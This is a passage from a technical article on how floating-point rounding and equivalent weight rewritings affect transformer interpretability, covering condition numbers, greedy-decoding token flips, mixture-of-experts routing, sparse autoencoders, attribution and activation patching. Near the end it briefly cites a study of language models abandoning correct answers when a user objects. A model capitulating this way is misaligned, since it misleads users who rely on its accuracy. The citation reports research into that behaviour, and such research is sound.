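In GPT-2 small, each head's product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64, and rounding its entries independently will almost certainly raise the rank to 768. In BF16, the added noise is about as strong as a singular value equal to 0.01% of the matrix's Frobenius norm. This is unlikely to affect the attention scores much, but anyone interpreting the matrix's weakest directions would be interpreting rounding error. Keeping the two factors separate instead of multiplying them avoids the problem.

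Some models routinely use this regrouping. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, the model stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values. *Multi-head Temporal Latent Attention* (2025) describes how the program absorbs W_K into the query side and W_V into the output matrix, so that it never has to compute the keys and values.

Multiplying the matrices can also avoid rounding error caused by bad coordinates. The query (0.5, 0.5) and the key (1, 0) have a dot product of 0.5. Suppose the published network stores the query multiplied by the T above and the key multiplied by T⁻¹. In BF16, the query becomes (1, 1) and the key becomes (129, −128), which gives a score of 1. If a researcher multiplies the two weight matrices together in high precision, T and T⁻¹ cancel before any query or key is rounded, and the score is close to 0.5.

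TransformerLens' optional refactoring, which splits the query-key product evenly between two new matrices, has a similar benefit. Of all pairs with the same product, an even split minimizes the product of their Frobenius norms. Rounding error in attention scores tends to grow with the norms of W_Q and W_K, so the refactoring is numerically safe even if the matrix that converts the old pair to the new one has a large condition number.

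### Whitening and near-null directions

Whitening rotates activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that the activations vary equally in every direction. The transformation's condition number is the largest standard deviation divided by the smallest.

Suppose the activations have 768 coordinates, the strongest component has a standard deviation of 100, and the weakest has 0.01, so the condition number is 10,000. Rounding the activations to BF16 adds a total error of about 0.17. If this error is spread evenly over the 768 directions, it is about 0.006 in each, more than half the standard deviation of the weakest component. Whitening scales up the weakest component, along with its rounding error, to the same standard deviation as the strongest. In FP32, the rounding error would be 65,536 times smaller.

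If the program undoes the whitening immediately, the scaling cancels in each coordinate and the network's output hardly changes. But a researcher who interprets the whitened coordinates could be misled, because some of them may be mostly noise.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) try to find the features that a network computes with. They first whiten each layer's activations, dropping the directions with almost no variance. They then rotate the activations again to align with the directions that most affect the next layer, drop the directions that have almost no effect on it, and rescale the rest by importance.

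Dropping the weakest directions limits the condition number, and the cut-off sets that limit. By default, their code treats a principal component as zero if it is below 10⁻¹⁵. If this applies to variances and the largest variance is 1, the remaining directions can have a condition number of up to about 30 million, which is enough to lose every correct digit in FP32.

A fixed cut-off can also fail to remove directions with zero variance, such as the one LayerNorm's centring creates. Computing the variances from a covariance matrix usually leaves an error of about the unit roundoff times the largest variance. If the largest variance is 100, that error is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ in FP32 and 10⁻¹⁴ in FP64. Both are above the cut-off of 10⁻¹⁵, so a zero-variance direction could survive it and contain only rounding error after whitening. A cut-off set relative to the largest variance would be safer.

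Dropping a direction isn't strictly an equivalent rewriting either. A direction that never varies in the researcher's data might matter on other inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues found the method useful on small networks trained for modular addition and image classification. On GPT-2 small and a one-million-parameter model, its features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Their suspected explanation, which doesn't involve rounding, is that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, and no change of basis can separate that many features.

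A companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), gives a stronger theoretical guarantee for an earlier version of the basis. It shows that applying any invertible matrix R to the activations first leaves this basis unchanged, up to reflections, provided certain eigenvalues are distinct.

In floating-point arithmetic, the guarantee weakens as κ(R) grows. The method starts from a matrix of the average products of pairs of activations. R enters each product twice, so the matrix's condition number can grow by a factor of κ(R)². Even if the original activations were already white, rounding error could erase the weakest direction once κ(R) reached about 4,000 in FP32, or about 95 million in FP64.

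The inverse-covariance inner product that Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed in 2023 has the same squared dependence. It compares two directions x and y in a language model by computing

x Cov⁻¹ yᵀ,

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, taken over the vocabulary. The condition number of Cov is the largest variance divided by the smallest. With standard deviations of 100 and 0.01 it is 10⁸, too large for FP32 to guarantee even one correct digit.

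Folding can make this calculation impossible. When TransformerLens folds the final LayerNorm of a model such as GPT-2, it also centres the unembedding weights that feed each logit. Every unembedding vector then has a mean of zero, so the covariance matrix has zero variance along the all-ones direction and no inverse. Rounding will usually leave a tiny variance there, and a program may return an inverse, without warning, whose entries depend mostly on rounding error. Removing the all-ones direction before computing the inner product avoids this problem. Llama models don't have this particular problem because they use RMSNorm.

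### Recovering values from keys

When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Graef and Wasielewski (2025), in *Slim attention*, propose storing only the keys and computing the values from them. With K and V as the keys and values and X as the attention input,

K = XW_K and V = XW_V, so V = K(W_K⁻¹W_V).

This halves the memory and can make generation up to twice as fast on long prompts. The method requires W_K, with all heads side by side, to be square and invertible, which it usually is in models that give each head its own keys. Graef and Wasielewski describe the method as exact and lossless, and argue that a large matrix is extremely unlikely to have a determinant of exactly zero.

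A matrix's determinant is a poor measure of how much the matrix amplifies rounding error. Half the identity matrix in 4,096 dimensions has a condition number of 1, although its determinant, 2⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, is so small that even FP64 rounds it to zero. The T in the earlier example has a much larger determinant, 2⁻⁷, but ruins a BF16 calculation.

The worst-case error depends on the condition number of W_K, but published values for trained models are hard to find. A random matrix gives a rough estimate. CodeLlama-7B, one of the listed models, uses vectors with 4,096 coordinates, and a square matrix of that size with independent normally distributed entries typically has a condition number of around 20,000. The worst-case error would then be about 75 times the size of the correct answer in BF16 and about 0.1% of it in FP32.

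The typical error is much smaller than the worst case, but still large. With such a random W_K and an unrelated W_V, rounding the keys to BF16 would change the recovered values by about 20%. Storing W_K⁻¹W_V in BF16 would add an error of similar size. Averaging the values over many tokens would cancel some of the error from rounding the keys. A trained W_K could be much better or much worse conditioned than a random one, so anyone who uses the method should compute the singular values of W_K first.

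The order of operations also affects the error. Graef and Wasielewski prefer to average the keys using the attention weights and then multiply the result by W_K⁻¹W_V once, because this requires less computation during generation. If the program rounds the averaged key to BF16, multiplying by the inverse magnifies that rounding error too. Keeping the average in FP32 avoids this with little overhead.

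Storing the keys in FP32 takes as much memory as storing both keys and values in BF16, so the memory saving disappears. Storing them in FP16 would reduce the typical error from 20% to about 2.6% without using more memory than BF16 keys, provided the keys fit within FP16's narrower range.

Storing X instead would avoid the inverse. In a model like CodeLlama-7B, X has as many numbers per token as K, and the program can compute both keys and values from it, though recomputing the keys takes extra work. The memory saving is larger for a model with wide key matrices. T5-11B has 1,024 numbers per token in X and 32,768 in its keys and values, so storing X would give the 32-fold reduction that Graef and Wasielewski quote for that model.

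Karbevski and Mijoski use a similar change of basis in *WK, WV is (Linearly) All You Need* to remove a quarter of the attention parameters in each layer. They prove that one of W_Q, W_K and W_V can be the identity matrix without limiting what attention can compute, and that under some conditions the preceding block can absorb the change. Making W_Q the identity in a trained model means replacing W_K with W_Q⁻¹W_K and W_V with W_Q⁻¹W_V, so the condition number of W_Q limits the accuracy. A model trained from the start with W_Q fixed as the identity doesn't need the inverse.

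## When a small difference changes a discrete choice

A bound on the forward error limits how far each number in a network can move, but a language model also uses its numbers to make discrete choices. When it generates text without random sampling, it picks the token with the highest logit. A mixture-of-experts model picks a few experts for each token, and some tools for interpreting activations pick a few features. A choice either stays the same or changes, so a tiny error may have no effect or a large one. Whether the choice changes depends on the margin, which is the winning option's lead over the runner-up.

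### The margin rule

Suppose no option's score differs by more than e between the original and the rewritten network. Then the winner's score can fall by at most e, and any other score can rise by at most e. A lead of m shrinks to m − 2e at worst, so the winner can't change if m is greater than 2e.

Take a winning logit of 21.5. BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart in this range, so let e be one such step.

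- If the runner-up has 18.5, the lead is 3. In the worst case the scores become 21.375 and 18.625, and the same token wins.
- If the runner-up has 21.375, the lead is 0.125. In the worst case the two scores swap, and the other token wins.

In the second case the winner may stay the same, because both scores might move the same way. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the winner changes if and only if some other option gains more on it than its lead over that option. A shift that all the logits share, such as the one from centring the unembedding, therefore does not affect the choice, and a researcher should remove it before measuring e.

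The rule is often too cautious, because the largest error in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens rarely falls on one of the top two. Measuring the change in the top token's lead is more precise and removes the need for the factor of two. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measure that change but still double it, so their threshold is twice as high as it needs to be.

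Felicio (2026) proves a version of this for probabilities in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. If the most likely token has a probability of 50% and the second most likely has 30%, they can't swap ranks unless at least 10% of the total probability moves from some tokens to others.

If the top two scores are exactly equal, even a tiny error can change which one is chosen. Such ties are common with BF16 logits because they have so few possible values. Across the models and texts that Felicio tested, between 0.15% and 6.21% of tokens had an exact tie.

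### How often the next token changes

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in BF16 and generated up to 128 tokens for each prompt. Their reference run processed one prompt at a time and one token per pass. They changed only how the program grouped the work. Handling four prompts together changed 69% of 150 texts, padding the prompts changed 68%, and checking four guessed tokens in one pass (a common way to speed up generation) changed 60%. Repeating the reference run changed none of 60 texts.

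Under the three changes, texts first diverged from the reference at 296 points. The median lead at those points was 0.125, one BF16 step, and the largest was 0.375, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) describes the same pattern in FP16, with a median lead of 0 at the points of divergence and 3.0 overall. In one case from *Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (2026), three runs produced the same 269 tokens and then diverged where the lead was 0.0625.

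Several groups have counted these flips, the tokens at which the top choice changes. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) counted them in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32,640 positions, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32.

| Study | What changed | Format | Flips per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and R | Tokens per pass, padding | BF16 | 7–9 |
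| Chu and colleagues | Batch size | BF16 | 3–13 |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Batch size | BF16 | 9.8 |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Batch size | FP16 | 1.4 |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Batch size | FP32 | 0 |

In a separate FP16 test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 flips, all at positions with a lead below 0.05. Even so, 96% of the positions with leads that small kept the same token.

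Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 and found that the size of the error inside the network was a poor guide to where flips happened. The error was about as large in texts that stayed the same as in texts that diverged, but the margin between the top two tokens differed by orders of magnitude. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 30 of the 59 texts that diverged did so at an exact BF16 tie. Recomputing just the logits in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001 raised the number of identical texts from 41 to 63 out of 100.

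None of these experiments changed the function or rewrote any weights. But the margin rule applies to errors from any source, so a folded network with errors of similar size should flip tokens at roughly similar rates.

### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy varied with the hardware, shows how much these flips can matter over a long answer. They tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, and two ordinary chat models. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the chat models up to 2,048. The twelve set-ups combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

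The table gives the standard deviations across the twelve set-ups on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy is in percentage points and answer length is in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 4,015 | 2,518 | 146 |
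| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 | 53 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 124 | 41 | 3 |

On the harder AIME'24 problems, the standard deviation of the first model's answer length was about 9,190 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32. The gaps between the most different set-ups were even larger.

In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same example, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. "Know" led by 0.125 in the logits in the first case and the two words were almost exactly tied in the second, so a single BF16 step was enough to change the word.

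Over 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere across the twelve set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. With Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast scheme, which combines 16-bit storage with 32-bit arithmetic, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and the model needed 34% less memory than in full FP32. Batch-invariant kernels are an alternative, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* points out that they don't make results match across different types of GPU.

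### When a token goes to a different expert

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores all the experts and keeps the k with the highest scores. The margin is the difference between the lowest score it keeps and the highest score it rejects. If no score changes by more than e and the margin is greater than 2e, the router keeps the same experts.

Swapping one expert for another makes the layer's output jump. Suppose a router keeps two experts, and its top three scores are 2, 1.001 and 1. A softmax over the two kept scores gives the second expert about 27% of the weight. If rounding lowers the second score by 0.001 and raises the third by the same amount, the third expert replaces the second, and about 27% of the mixture now comes from a different subnetwork.

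TransformerLens' documentation gives this as the reason why logit errors vary more than usual in these models. In tests on Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, the absolute error of the logits in half precision had a standard deviation of about 0.002, measured against the default model. The margin rule needs the maximum error for e, so this figure can't be used there, even though it is tiny compared with a typical lead of 3. If a few tokens went to different experts, their errors could be far larger than the rest.

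Skipping the weight processing, one of the documentation's two remedies, removes only the error that the rewriting adds, so a different batch size can still change which expert is chosen. The other remedy, higher precision, makes all the rounding errors smaller, so it keeps more of the close decisions from changing.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the swaps in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, then ran the same text through another program, Megatron. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The two programs do the arithmetic differently throughout, so a folded copy run with the same code as the original would probably cause fewer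 swaps.

They also measured the KL divergence between the two programs' predictions, which is zero for identical predictions. It was 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no router. When they recorded the expert choices in SGLang and forced Megatron to use them, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so most of the extra difference came from the routing. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same method during another model's training.

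One swap can also cause others, because it changes the input to every later router. Wang (2026), in *Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation*, made small updates to the base version of the same Qwen model and tested individual swaps. On one prompt, a single swap accounted for twelve later changes of expert. On another, the predictions jumped after the update. Forcing the swap in the pre-update model reproduced the jump, and undoing it in the updated model removed the jump. The most probable token stayed the same throughout, so comparing only the chosen tokens would have missed the change in predictions.

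A researcher who applies the margin rule to a whole network therefore has to check the routers in order, because the error at the tenth router is small only if the first nine made the same choices. Wang proves that if each router in turn has a large enough margin, all the choices stay the same.

Models with many experts have more near ties. *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) trained small models with the same total size but different numbers of experts, and counted a decision as a near tie if the gap was below 1% of the spread of that token's scores. The share of near ties rose from 2.7% with 8 experts to 23% with 64. The error figure for Mixtral may therefore be too low for newer models, which often have over a hundred experts per layer.

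### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The top-k version scores every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. The margin rule for experts also applies here.

Suppose k is 2 and the highest scores are 3, 1.01 and 1. An error of 0.01 in each score can replace the second feature with the third. The second feature's coefficient then falls from 1.01 to zero, although its score changed by only 0.01. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) makes the same point about paraphrases, where a feature can disappear because features with similar scores outrank it, even though the evidence for it remains.

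*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how much such swaps matter when a researcher sets one feature in an earlier layer to zero. On five public pairs of top-k dictionaries, this changed which features the later layer selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in the coefficients. In a pair of dictionaries that used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, features whose scores crossed zero accounted for only 5%. A ReLU coefficient shrinks gradually to zero, so a small error in the score causes a small error in the coefficient.

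Setting a feature to zero is a much larger change than rounding. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in only 19–25% of cases, and rounding should change it even less often. A researcher can find the features whose selection might change with rounding by comparing each score with the cut-off. If a rounding error can remove a feature from the list, finding that feature on the list is weak evidence that the two networks differ.

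### Comparing both networks on the same text

After the first flipped token, the two networks have different input text, so any later difference between them combines rounding error with the ordinary effect of that change. Chu and colleagues measured how far the keys that Llama-3.1-8B stored for each token were from the reference. This distance stayed small and steady before the first flip, then jumped 41-fold in the last layer at the first different token.

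Comparing the texts position by position doesn't help either, because if one network merely adds a word, the comparison can count every later token as different. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, of the texts that diverged from the reference, two thirds later shared a run of eight tokens with it.

Long texts also make rare flips look common. If each token had an independent 0.7% chance of flipping, 59% of 128-token texts and 99.9% of 1,000-token texts would change. Khan and R measured flips in about 0.7% of tokens and changes in 60% of texts when checking four tokens per pass. But the 0.7% figure came from one type of mathematics problem, on which only 41% of texts changed, so the flips probably cluster in some texts. The percentage of changed texts therefore depends heavily on their length and subject.

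To prevent a flip at one position from changing the input at the next, researchers can give both networks the same fixed text and compare their predictions at every position. This method, called teacher forcing, lets every position count towards the flip rate. Felicio measures flips this way. Chu and colleagues instead let the model generate freely and discard everything after the first flip, which is also fair but leaves fewer positions to compare.

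The batch size and the way the program splits the text should be the same for both networks, since differences in these alone can flip tokens. The test should also cover several text lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the lead at over half of positions in 256-token texts but at none in 512-token texts. A researcher who tested only the longer texts would conclude that the noise floor was zero.

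In a mixture-of-experts model, the original and rewritten networks can use different experts even when the text is fixed. The effect of these differences can be separated from the rest of the error by running the comparison again with the rewritten network forced to use the original's expert choices, as Ma and colleagues did with their two programs.

A fixed text can't show whether a flip changes the final answer. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16, 19 of 100 answers to mathematics problems changed between right and wrong, although the number of correct answers rose only from 27 to 28. On programming problems, 26% of the generated texts were identical, but 98% gave the same test results. To test whether a rewritten network solves the same problems, researchers should therefore let both networks write full answers and compare the results problem by problem.

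## Whether equal outputs support equal explanations

If a network and its rewritten copy give the same logits on a test text, they behave alike on that text. Most interpretability findings are about a network's internals, such as which attention head has large weights, which component raised a logit or which direction stores a fact. Even when the logits match exactly, only some of these findings hold for both networks.

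### Weights that change while the outputs don't

An attention head multiplies its input by W_V and then by W_O. Suppose a head has a single internal coordinate, W_V is the column (3, 4), and W_O is the row (1, 0). Multiplying W_V by 8 and dividing W_O by 8 leaves their product unchanged. Scaling by a power of two adds no rounding error here, so the logits match bit for bit. But the norm of W_V rises from 5 to 40, and the norm of W_O falls from 1 to 0.125. A researcher who ranks heads by the size of W_V would rank this head much higher after the change, even though its output is the same.

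Folding the normalization gains into the weights can also change cosine similarities. Suppose an early component writes to the residual stream along (1, 1), a later neuron reads with weights (1, −1), and the RMSNorm between them has gains of 10 and 1. In the published weights the two directions are perpendicular, which suggests that the component doesn't affect the neuron. After folding, the neuron's weights are (10, −1), and their cosine similarity with (1, 1) is 0.63. The folded weights correctly show an effect here, because the normalization turns (1, 1) into (10, 1) and the neuron receives 10 − 1 = 9.

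The composition score from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework extends this comparison to pairs of heads. It is the Frobenius norm of the product of the writing and reading matrices, divided by the product of their separate norms. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between these matrices can change the score, and they found that it changed substantially after the usual weight preprocessing. Scaling the coordinates unequally can change the score, although rotating them does not.

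Their alternative measure considers only how far two heads' subspaces overlap and ignores the norms. Rewriting a head's internal coordinates does not change it, but folding unequal gains still does, because the gains tilt the subspace that the head reads from. Wang (2026) keeps the norms in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, arguing that a direction with a larger singular value carries a stronger signal.

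Interventions give better evidence than either score. Wang used the scores to pick a two-dimensional subspace of the stream in each of six models. Deleting that subspace removed 82–96% of the models' ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Anyone who rotates the stream can repeat the test by rotating the subspace with it.

### Are attributions from raw weights wrong?

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into each component's contribution. This works because the final residual stream vector is the sum of the components' outputs and the unembedding is linear. TransformerLens recommends folded weights for this method and warns that raw weights give "different (wrong)" attributions.

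Suppose the final residual stream vector is (7, 1), so RMSNorm divides by 5. The gains are 0.5 and 4, and the token's unembedding weights are both 1. Component A wrote (5, 0) and component B wrote (2, 1).

- With folded weights, A contributes 5 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.5 and B contributes (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1. The total is 1.5, which is the actual logit.
- With raw unembedding weights and no gain, A contributes 1 and B contributes 0.6. The order is reversed, and the total of 1.6 isn't the logit.

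So the warning is correct about a common shortcut, multiplying a component's output by the unembedding without applying the gain. It is too strong as a claim about raw weights in general, because a researcher who applies the gain separately also gets 0.5 and 1 from the published weights. Folding mainly makes it harder to leave out the gain by mistake, and checking that the contributions add up to the logit would catch the error.

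Folded attributions have their own error because they treat the normalization's divisor as fixed. If A were removed from the example, the stream would be (2, 1), RMSNorm would divide by 1.58, and the logit would more than double to 3.16, even though A's folded attribution is +0.5.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They compared each head's attribution with the change in the logit when they subtracted that head's output from the final residual stream. The average gap was 49% of the average true effect. This error is not caused by limited numerical precision, and it is far larger than most rounding errors.

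Other quantities depend on how the weights are written, though neither version is wrong. If a head's value bias adds 0.4 to a logit on every prompt, moving that bias into the layer's output bias lowers the head's attribution by 0.4. Setting the head's output to zero then has a different effect in the two networks. There is often an alternative that has the same effect in both. Here, the head's output can be replaced with its average over many prompts, because the average includes the constant.

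| Quantity | Rewriting that changes it | Version that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of W_V and W_O | Scaling one up and the other down | Norm of their product |
| Attribution for one token's logit | Centring the unembedding | Attribution for the difference between two tokens' logits |
| Effect of zeroing a head | Moving the value biases | Effect of replacing its output with the average |
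| Length of the stream vector | Centring the writing matrices | Length after subtracting the mean |
| Which coordinates are large | Rotating the stream | Dot products between stream vectors |

When a researcher rewrites a network as an equivalent one, they know which matrices turned one into the other. Separately trained networks don't come with such matrices, even if they behave alike. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers to predict the same four-state random process. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but the cosine similarity between their weights was near zero.

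Schiffman then found a three-dimensional subspace in each network that was necessary and sufficient for the task. The subspaces were almost perpendicular, yet the activity inside them had a correlation of about 0.99. The dynamics of that activity had nearly the same eigenvalues as the process. Schiffman therefore argues that explanations should describe what such networks share instead of one set of weights.

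Another of Schiffman's experiments shows a limit of that approach. Three networks learned modular addition using different sets of rotations. No change of coordinates turns one set into another, so the networks' equal outputs had different explanations.

### Outlier coordinates and finite precision

A rotation can also erase a pattern that researchers want to explain. In large transformers, outlier coordinates in the residual stream can be up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This would be odd if the choice of coordinates were arbitrary, because a large feature pointing in a random direction would spread over all of them. When some coordinates stand out, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis.

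Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch. They measured this pattern with kurtosis, which is about 3 if a vector's coordinates look normally distributed and higher if a few are extreme. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

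One suggested cause was rounding. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so training might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this in two ways on a version of the model whose normalization doesn't depend on the basis.

1. They rotated all the weights of the trained model. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between random seeds. Its baseline was about 3.02 nats.
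2. They trained new models with fixed rotations between the stream and the blocks. These learned as well as the original. When all the blocks shared one rotation, the outliers vanished from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for their calculations.

They concluded that rounding was not the main cause, though they called the case "not completely airtight". The remaining cause they suspected was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this, reporting that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had no privileged basis.

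The trained network has an outlier coordinate and the rotated one does not, though their losses are almost the same. The outlier therefore reflects how training went more than what the network computes. Researchers who study training have good reason to keep the published weights, but those who study the function should be wary of explanations that depend on a particular coordinate of the residual stream.

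### Patching effects near the noise floor

Finite precision matters more for small effects. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt, then subtracts the original logit from the patched one to measure the effect. Suppose the exact logits are 3.000 without the patch and 3.005 with it, and rounding can change their difference by up to 0.01. The measured effect could then be anything from −0.005 to 0.015, so the researcher can't tell whether the patch raises or lowers the logit. An error of 0.01 is about 0.3% of the logit but 200% of the effect. The subtraction has a condition number of about 1,200 (6.005 / 0.005).

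If the program stores its logits in BF16, the same effect is measured as exactly zero, because BF16 numbers are about 0.016 apart in this range and both logits round to 3. A researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the component does nothing. The spacing is wider for larger logits, and in *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), changing only the batch shape moved answer scores by a median of 0.25.

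According to *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Pythia-70M is an extreme case, with logits near 1,000, where adjacent BF16 numbers are 4 or 8 apart. Its loss rose from 4.55 nats in FP32 to 6.68 in BF16, and the loss of a rewritten version rose equally. With BF16 weights and FP32 arithmetic, the loss was 4.56. If most of each logit is an offset shared by all the tokens, centring the unembedding would remove it, and BF16 could then store the differences between logits more finely. That would make the centred network better than the original for measuring patching effects.

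Averaging over prompts reduces random noise. If the noise in each measured effect is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, averaging over 100 prompts reduces it to 0.001, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.005. The error from rounded weights doesn't average away, but much of it cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. If rounding adds 0.02 to the logit both with and without the patch, logits of 3.000 and 3.005 become 3.020 and 3.025, and the difference is still 0.005.

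*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that in merged models run in BF16, 75–90% of one measure of what each block adds to an activation difference was rounding error. Its direction had little to do with the FP32 result. Comparisons between conditions were still valid because the rounding error was the same in each and subtracted out.

The cancellation requires both runs to use the same code and batch shape, which is easy to forget after switching to the slower attention routine to view attention weights. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in FP32 the fast and slow routines agree to within 0.0001 in every logit. In BF16, the largest difference in a logit averaged 2.08, and the top token changed on 8% of prompts. Comparing a patched run that uses one routine with a baseline that uses the other would therefore mostly measure the difference between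 the routines, rather than the effect of the patch.

Automated circuit discovery depends on measuring many small effects. The ACDC algorithm patches one connection at a time and removes it if the effect is below a threshold. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, found that rounding all of GPT-2's weights and activations to 8 bits made the algorithm much worse at recovering a known circuit. Some effects rounded to zero, and others vanished when added to larger numbers in the residual stream. Using FP32 for the attention head under test, 8 bits for the other heads and BF16 for the rest of the network largely fixed this and cut the running time by about 80%. This suggests that high precision matters most along the path that carries the difference made by the patch.

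### Gradients and weak singular directions

Attribution patching replaces the second run with a gradient. It multiplies the gradient of the logit with respect to an activation by the change in that activation between two prompts. This avoids subtracting two nearly equal logits, although the change in the activation is still a difference between two rounded numbers. In FP16, a very small gradient can also round to zero, because the smallest positive number in that format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

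The size of the gradient with respect to an activation depends on how the weights are written. Doubling the activation and halving the weights applied to it halves the gradient, but the product of the gradient and the change in activation stays the same, so researchers should compare these products.

Backpropagation is also safer than estimating gradients from tiny changes to the input, which gave Islam and colleagues their huge, misleading slopes.

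Singular directions can also move without any visible change in the outputs. For example, if a matrix has singular values of 0.5, 0.0010 and 0.0009, and rounding adds 0.0001 to each of the two entries that connect the directions with the two smallest values, both of those directions turn by 32 degrees, although the added amount is only 0.02% of the largest singular value.

The two directions turn because the gap between their singular values is small. Two strong directions with singular values of 0.5000 and 0.4999 would turn just as far. In both cases the plane that the pair spans stays where it was, so explaining the plane is safer than explaining either direction.

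Yamagiwa and colleagues' subspace measure has a related weakness. It gives a head's weakest direction the same weight as its strongest, so rounding error in a very weak direction can affect the score even if the error barely changes the head's output.

### Explanations in different number formats

Published tests of whether explanations survive folding itself are hard to find, but several recent studies changed the precision and kept the explanation fixed.

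Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property such as sentiment from a model's activations. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models in one configuration, then ran them in others, varying the numerical format and batch size. At the last prompt token, only 0.076% of predictions changed. In FP32, when only the batch size varied, none of the 201,960 predictions changed.

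Most of the changes came later, when the models generated text. Where two runs had produced different tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where the tokens matched. Most of the instability therefore came from differences in the probes' input, not from the probes themselves. Methods that depend on close comparisons between activations were less stable. With BF16, the lists of each activation's ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.95 between runs, where 1 would mean identical lists.

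Behavioural labels can be less stable than probe results. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied why language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Switching from FP32 to BF16 or FP16 changed the label on more than 10% of their test conversations. This is larger than their main causal effect, a 4.8 percentage point drop in the rate of reversed answers after they removed one direction from Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream. Label changes to and from "reversed" partly cancel in the overall rate, so an effect of this size might still be detectable in BF16, but they reasonably ran everything in FP32.

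They also found that, even in FP32, TransformerLens's generation code fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations on Llama-3.1-8B, while another program with the same weights did so in under 1%. A gap that large is more likely to come from a difference in the code than from ordinary rounding. They therefore compared only runs from the same program.

Sparse-autoencoder features are a harder test. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits, used the same autoencoder throughout, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.9 with the originals.

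| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

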